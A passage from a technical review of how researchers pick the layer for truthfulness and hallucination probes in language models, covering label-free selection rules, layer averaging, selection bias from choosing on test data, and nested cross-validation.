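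For example, layer 8 of Poulis and colleagues' model would look excellent in validation on affirmative city statements alone, but probes at that layer give reversed results on negated statements. Their AUROC averaged over both kinds is about 0.5, so validating on both would rule the layer out.

An average can still hide a failure in one domain if there are many others. A layer that scores 0.95 on ten domains and 0.10 on one averages 0.87, which is higher than the average of a layer that scores 0.85 on all eleven. Reporting the lowest score next to the average reveals the failure. The method also fails if every domain shares the same shortcut, for example if all the false answers followed an instruction to lie.

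Labelled data from other domains can improve the probe itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, trained a detector on each of several question-answering datasets and combined them for use on a new dataset, weighting each detector by how well it predicted held-out answers there. With 50 labelled questions from the new dataset, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.773 to 0.817. This is evidence that answers from other domains carry useful information, but the experiment did not compare ways of picking the layer.

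### Choosing without labels

The simplest rule is to fix the layer before looking at any scores, so that the choice can't be overfitted to them. Burns and colleagues used the last layer, and the middle layer is a common choice today.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941 and the last layer 0.918, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in hindsight. The best layer was always near the middle: the 14th for Llama, the 16th for Mistral and the 18th for Qwen. A fixed depth is riskier when the task changes. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the best layer ranged from 38% to 63% of the depth within a single model, and in Poulis and colleagues' sweep, the truth of sums became readable at much later layers than the truth of facts about cities.

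Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, instead use the activations' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. To estimate it, they divide the distance from each activation to its second-nearest neighbour in the dataset by the distance to its nearest. In theory, the share of activations for which this ratio exceeds x is x^(−D), where D is the intrinsic dimension. If half the ratios exceed 1.07, then D = ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10. If half exceed only 1.035, D is about 20.

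Wang and colleagues observed that the intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again near the end, where the second peak may be higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects wording, as the model prepares to predict the next token. Their rule, called FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension), has three steps:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer and list the layers where it peaks.
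2. Starting from the lowest layer, discard a peak if the dimension then climbs steadily over the next few layers to a higher value. The main experiments look seven layers ahead.
3. Keep the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none remains.

They compared this rule with six others by training a small neural network at each chosen layer on the activations at the last token of the model's answer. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering and two summarization datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

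| How the layer is picked | Needs labels | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak (FEPoID) | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Most directions in use (RankMe) | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Least bending from token to token | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
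| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Largest training gradient | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Most consistent gradient | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

FEPoID had the highest average in all four columns, but for Llama on question answering it nearly tied with validation loss (0.7253 against 0.7250). On one of those datasets, TriviaQA, validation loss picked a clearly better layer, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.752. FEPoID's advantage was larger on summaries.

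Choosing a layer this way requires no labels, but training the probe still does, and the same labels can be used to compute a validation score. FEPoID saves little time, taking about 10 seconds over all of Llama's layers compared with about 30 for validation loss. The comparison may also understate how well validation works, because Wang and colleagues picked the layer by loss but reported AUROC. Loss penalizes a probe for overconfident probabilities even when it ranks the answers well, so picking by validation AUROC could have led to a better layer.

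A more basic limit is that a criterion without labels does not depend on what the probe is supposed to detect. On the same texts, it picks the same layer for truth, topic and sentiment, even if these are easiest to read at different depths.

### Combining several locations

If several layers do about equally well, a probe can use all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, did this with attention heads. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. The procedure is as follows:

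1. Train a preliminary probe on each head's output at the last token, using 41 datasets together.
2. Measure the accuracy of every probe on each dataset's own validation examples.
3. Keep the best one or two heads for each dataset and remove duplicates.
4. Join the outputs of the remaining heads into one long vector and train the final probe on it.

Selecting one head per dataset gives at most 41 heads, each contributing up to 128 numbers. This method can select a head that is useful for only one kind of question. Ranking heads by average accuracy would make that less likely.

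Liu and colleagues tested the final probe on eight datasets from three types of task that were absent from both training and selection. Its average accuracy was 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the mean-difference method, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had accuracies of only 54% and 51% on the same datasets.

Most of that improvement probably comes from the wider range of training data, since accuracy generally rose as the researchers added training tasks. Heads also beat residual-stream activations by at least 3 percentage points, but this compares two kinds of activation. The main results therefore don't show how much combining several locations gained over using the best single head or layer. Taking more heads per dataset did not reliably help.

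Lee and colleagues compare several layers with a single layer more directly, using a method called LayerMix. They score every layer by five-fold cross-validation, keep the five with the highest AUROC, train a separate logistic regression at each, and average the five probabilities. The chosen layers are usually consecutive, such as layers 17 to 21 for Qwen on TruthfulQA.

| Layers used | Average AUROC |
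|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer in hindsight | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix scores only 0.002 higher than the best single layer, but that layer was picked with hindsight, which LayerMix doesn't require. A comparison with the single layer that has the best cross-validated score would be more useful, because researchers would otherwise use that layer. Lee and colleagues estimate that LayerMix raises 15% to 20% fewer false alarms than the middle layer when both detect 90% of the incorrect answers.

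The gain from averaging is small because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same running sum, so their probes make nearly the same mistakes. An AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a separation of about 2.35 standard deviations. If five such probes had independent noise, their average would have a separation of 5.3 and an AUROC above 0.999. The measured 0.954 is roughly what five equally good probes would reach if their noise had a correlation of 0.97. Averaging still protects against an unlucky choice of layer.

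CLAP, a more elaborate probe that learns how much weight to give each layer for each input, did not help either. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same activations, and it reached 0.928, less than the middle layer alone.

### Do the chosen layers transfer?

LayerMix picks its layers and tests its probes within one dataset at a time. Lee and colleagues found that the truth directions of their three datasets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. In their small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared TruthfulQA answers. The difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect prepared answers gave a direction whose AUROC was 0.477, about chance, on 817 answers that the model had written itself.

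That result shows that the direction did not transfer, but the layer may still have been suitable. A new probe trained on the model's own answers might have worked well there. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweeps for LLaMA, the best layer for judging prepared answers was also nearly the best for predicting success on trivia questions, given a new probe. The same layer can therefore work for similar tasks, even if each task needs its own probe. It won't work if the model has not yet worked out the answer at that depth, as with Poulis and colleagues' sums.

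Reusing a trained probe is much less safe. Whether it works can depend on the layer, as it does for negated statements, but a better layer is not always enough. The probe that moved from layer 4 to layer 22 is an example.

None of these experiments directly tests which selection method finds the most transferable layer. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they keep whole types of task out of both training and selection, but they do not compare their rule with others on the same probe. In a direct test, researchers would take several labelled domains and hold one out. For each method, they would use the other domains to pick a layer and train a probe on it, then apply the probe unchanged to the held-out domain. They would compare its score with the scores of the same kind of probe trained on other layers, to measure how much a better choice of layer could have improved the result. They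 would also compare it with a new probe trained on part of the held-out domain, to measure how much the result depends on the training data.

Until such results exist, averaging scores over varied domains is the best-supported way to pick a layer for a probe that must work on new text. The domains should include cases where truth conflicts with polarity, obedience and likelihood. If labels come from only one domain, a layer in the middle of the high-scoring range is safer than the earliest layer to reach the maximum, because probes rely on wording or polarity most often in early layers.

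## How much does choosing the layer on test data inflate the score?

Choosing the layer with the highest test score and then reporting that same score leads to selection bias, even if no test item was in the training set and all layers are equally good.

### Why the best of many scores is biased

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them would classify 90% of an unlimited supply of statements correctly. On a test set of 500 statements, each probe will get about 450 right, but one might get 443 and another 458. The standard error of the accuracy is

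√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points

A single probe is about as likely to score too high as too low, so its score is unbiased. The highest of 32 scores falls below 90% only if all 32 do. If the errors at different layers were independent, the chance of that would be about one in four billion.

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about 2.07 × 1.34 ≈ 2.8 points too high, and a researcher would report 92.8% for a probe that is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy on new statements would drop back to 90%, which could look like a failure to generalize.

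Real layers do not have independent errors, because their probes read similar activations and face the same test statements. If the errors at any two layers have correlation r, we can write

score of layer l = 90% + 1.34 × (√r · z₀ + √(1 − r) · z_l)

where z₀ and all the z_l are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared term z₀ reflects how easy this particular test set happens to be. It moves all the scores up or down together and averages zero, so it adds no bias. Only the layer's own luck, z_l, affects which layer comes out on top, so the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At r = 0.9, it falls from 2.8 to about 0.9 points.

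Researchers can estimate r by counting the statements that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If two probes are each right on 450 of the 500 statements, there are about 9 such statements at r = 0.9 and about 45 at r = 0.5, where the bias is about 2 points.

Searching over four token positions and five templates as well raises the number of candidates from 32 to 32 × 4 × 5 = 640. The table gives the average bias in percentage points, again assuming that all candidates have a true accuracy of 90%.

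| Search | 500 items, independent errors | 500 items, r = 0.9 | 100 items, independent errors | 100 items, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 640 combinations | 4.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

The normal approximation overstates the bias for 100 items with independent errors, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Exact calculations give 5.7 and 7.9 points instead of 6.2 and 9.3.

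Searching twenty times as many candidates increases the bias by only about half, whereas using a test set one fifth the size more than doubles it. However, r is probably lower in the larger search, because changing the template or token position usually alters the activations more than moving up one layer does.

The bias is smaller if some layers are clearly worse, because they are unlikely to be chosen. If only 8 equally good layers could realistically be chosen and their errors were independent, the bias would be 1.9 points for 500 items. If one layer is far better than the rest, there is almost no bias. The score is therefore most inflated when many layers are about equally good, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

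### A partial check on real data

Sadeghi and Becker ran a related check, though it doesn't directly test the choice of layer. At each of ten depths, they compared six candidate directions for the probe and reported the best one's AUROC, using the same held-out examples to pick the direction and to score it. They then repeated the analysis for truth and sentiment, picking the direction on one half of the held-out data and scoring it on the other.

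The AUROC of the layer used in the paper's main experiments stayed within 0.006 of the best layer's in every case. The best layer changed in only one of the six combinations of model and target, where layer 16 overtook layer 14 by 0.002.

But they still compared the layers by their scores on the second half. A direct test would be to pick the layer using the first half, then compare its score on the second half with the highest score any layer gets there.

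Their results still allow an estimate of the layer bias. In LLaMA, the layer-14 truth probe had an AUROC of 0.960 (95% interval 0.952 to 0.968), which implies a standard error of about 0.004. The best of ten equally good layers would on average score about 0.006 too high if the layers' errors were independent, and about 0.002 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

That interval treats all 2,938 held-out answers as independent, although there are about seven per question. At the extreme, if the probe got either all of a question's answers right or all of them wrong, there would be only 409 independent observations, one per question. The standard error would then be about 2.7 times as large, and the bias at r = 0.9 would be about 0.005.

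The inflation is mild here because the test set is large and the curve is flat from three eighths of the depth upwards, so the choice of layer within that range has little effect on the score. The errors of neighbouring layers should also be highly correlated. With a small test set, however, a flat curve would mean that many layers could score high by chance.

None of this affects the main results of Sadeghi and Becker, because they fixed the layer in advance, at about 0.44 of the depth.

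### Which data picked the layer?

Choosing the layer on test data is more of a concern when the test set is small. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on four datasets of 400 items each. For each model and dataset, the main results give the AUROC at the "best block", the layer with the highest average over three random seeds.

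Of the 400 items, 280 were for training, 40 for validation and 80 for testing. Aiersilan scored the probes on the test items but does not state whether the layer was chosen using test or validation scores. If it was chosen using validation scores, the choice does not bias the reported AUROCs, although 40 items are too few to pick a layer reliably.

If test scores were used to choose the layer, the bias could be noticeable. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.914. With 40 true and 40 false answers, the standard error would be about 0.033. The best of ten equally good layers would then score about 0.016 too high on average, if the sampling errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.9.

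Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the score by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset. If the best layers were chosen using test scores, noise alone could produce most of that difference, and the fixed layer might be just as good.

It is also uncertain which layer is best. On a set of simple synthetic facts, small neural-network probes did best at layer 28 in Llama, 20 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Aiersilan calls these picks arbitrary because several late layers reached an AUROC of about 1.000. The picks are therefore not evidence that truth emerges later in Llama than in Mistral or Qwen.

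Selection bias cannot explain the paper's main finding. The probes scored at least 0.904, while methods that compare several sampled answers scored at most 0.541. But the probes had an advantage, since each could use the best of 29 or 33 layers and each sampling method had only one score. That advantage could change the ranking if the scores were closer.

Lee and colleagues say they used hindsight to pick the best single layer, which they call the "oracle". This makes its average AUROC of 0.952 slightly too high. LayerMix picked its layers within the training data, so its 0.954 does not have this bias.

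The comparison therefore slightly understates LayerMix's advantage over a single layer picked without test data. On TruthfulQA, which has 4,135 examples and is the smallest of the three datasets, the oracle's bias would be about 0.002 if ten layers were equally good and r = 0.9, which is as large as LayerMix's whole lead. A table on the number of layers has a row for one layer, but that row is labeled "oracle" and repeats the oracle's scores, so it doesn't show how a layer picked without test data would score.

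Bajwa and Poesio picked their detection layers by cross-validation and based their conclusions on separate datasets, so the choice of layer did not inflate those scores. But the smallest of these datasets has only 54 examples. At an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.06, so even in a comparison of five probes at one layer, one could easily score best by chance.

Li and colleagues, who combine detectors from several datasets for use on a new one, separated the choice of layer most fully from the test data. They split the questions in each of the other datasets into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation. For each model, they then chose the layer with the highest average validation AUROC and used it in every experiment on the new dataset.

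| Study | Data that picked the layer | Could picking the layer inflate the reported score? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker, main results | None, depth fixed in advance | No |
| Aiersilan | Not stated | Only if test scores picked it |
| Lee and colleagues, oracle | Evaluation scores, in hindsight | Yes, slightly |
| Lee and colleagues, LayerMix | Inner folds of the training data | No |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Cross-validation on the training data | No, for scores on the separate datasets |
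| Li and colleagues | Validation questions from other datasets | No |

### How to get an honest score

The simplest remedy is a separate validation set. A researcher with 500 labelled statements outside the training set could use 250 to choose the layer, token and template, and the other 250 to score that combination once. This removes the bias, but halving the test set raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.9 points.

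Nested cross-validation avoids sacrificing so much data. With five outer and five inner folds, it works as follows:

1. Split all the labelled data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining 80%, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation at every layer. These five parts are the inner folds.
3. Pick the layer with the highest average inner score.
4. Train a new probe at that layer on the whole 80%, and score it once on the outer fold.
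5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

Ordinary cross-validation stops after the inner part. The researcher picks the layer with the highest average score and reports that average. Each probe is scored on items it wasn't trained on, but the researcher also uses those scores to choose the layer, so the reported score is again the highest of many.

The outer folds may pick different layers, so their average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and not one probe. To get a probe for use, the researcher applies the inner procedure to all the data. With 32 layers, the nested version needs 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 inner probes and 5 outer ones. This is usually practical for linear probes, since the model has to produce the activations only once.

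Lee and colleagues also tried nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds. Their estimates changed by at most 0.010, which they take as a sign that bias is negligible. A small change is unsurprising, since LayerMix already picked its layers within the training folds. That maximum is five times LayerMix's lead over the oracle, but a change that affected both methods equally would leave the lead the same. In paired tests on the same examples, the lead was statistically significant in six of nine combinations of model and dataset.

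A validation set or an outer fold helps only if its items are separate from the training data, so all versions of the same question should go into the same part. Li and colleagues have 15 responses for each question, five to each of three wordings, and keep all 15 together. Statements about cities should be split by city, so that "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Poland" end up in the same part.

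Aiersilan says only that the split balances true and false items. If the split ignores everything else, each true answer in the test set has a 70% chance of having its false counterpart in the training set.

The synthetic dataset's source lists contain 78 facts, each giving one true and one false item, or 156 items in total. A set of 400 items must therefore reuse some facts, perhaps in different wordings. Unless the split keeps items about the same fact together, the probe may be tested on facts it was trained on, which could contribute to the nearly perfect scores.

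This kind of overlap can inflate the score at every layer, even one chosen in advance. It may also change which layer scores highest, for example if it helps most in early layers, where the wording is easy to read from the activations. Nested cross-validation doesn't correct this unless both the inner and outer folds keep related items together.

Reporting the score at every layer, with confidence intervals, lets readers see whether the best layer is clearly better than the others. The intervals should come from resampling questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

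Two layers can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap. For truth in Qwen, Sadeghi and Becker report an interval of 0.954 to 0.969 at their chosen layer and 0.959 to 0.973 at the best one. Both layers are tested on the same questions, so much of the uncertainty is shared and would cancel in a direct comparison. If each layer has a standard error of 0.004 and the two estimates are correlated at r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.0018, so even a gap of 0.005 could be real. To compare two layers, a researcher should resample the questions and compute the difference in AUROC each time. This requires saving every layer's score for every item, which Sadeghi and Becker did not do for truth and sentiment.

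Fixing the token, template and layer before seeing any scores eliminates this selection bias and requires no extra data. The researcher can still run a sweep afterwards to see whether another layer would have done better, as long as the score at the planned layer remains the main result. Anyone who does search should report how many combinations they tried, including abandoned ones.

### Picking the layer with labels from the target domain

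Suppose a researcher trains probes on statements about cities and wants to know whether they transfer to statements about medicines. Picking the layer that scores best on the medicine statements causes a separate problem, because it uses labels that a user of the probe may not have.

Consider 32 layers where every probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on new statements about cities. On medicines, the probes at 8 layers have a true AUROC of 0.85 and those at the other 24 have 0.50. City data cannot distinguish the good layers from the bad ones. A layer picked at random has an expected AUROC on medicines of

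(8 × 0.85 + 24 × 0.50) / 32 ≈ 0.59

If the researcher picks the layer using labelled statements about medicines, the probe scores 0.85. New statements about medicines would confirm that score, because the probe does work on them. Using separate validation and test sets therefore removes the noise, but the score still shows only that a good layer exists. It doesn't show that someone with only city data could have found that layer.

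For example, reporting only the layer whose probe transferred best from affirmative to negated statements would hide the early layers where the probes of Poulis and colleagues gave reversed results. This would happen even with unlimited test data.

Researchers can legitimately use target labels to choose the layer if those labels will also be available in practice, but the labels then count as training data. A researcher who used 50 labelled statements about medicines to choose the layer should compare the result with that of a probe trained on the same 50. To claim that a probe transfers without target labels, a researcher has to choose the layer using other domains, as Li and colleagues do.

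Moving a probe to a new dataset can also lower its score by far more than choosing the layer on test data could plausibly inflate it. Lee and colleagues moved probes between their three datasets in Mistral-7B, using the oracle layer and adapting each probe with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. The average AUROC was still 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.
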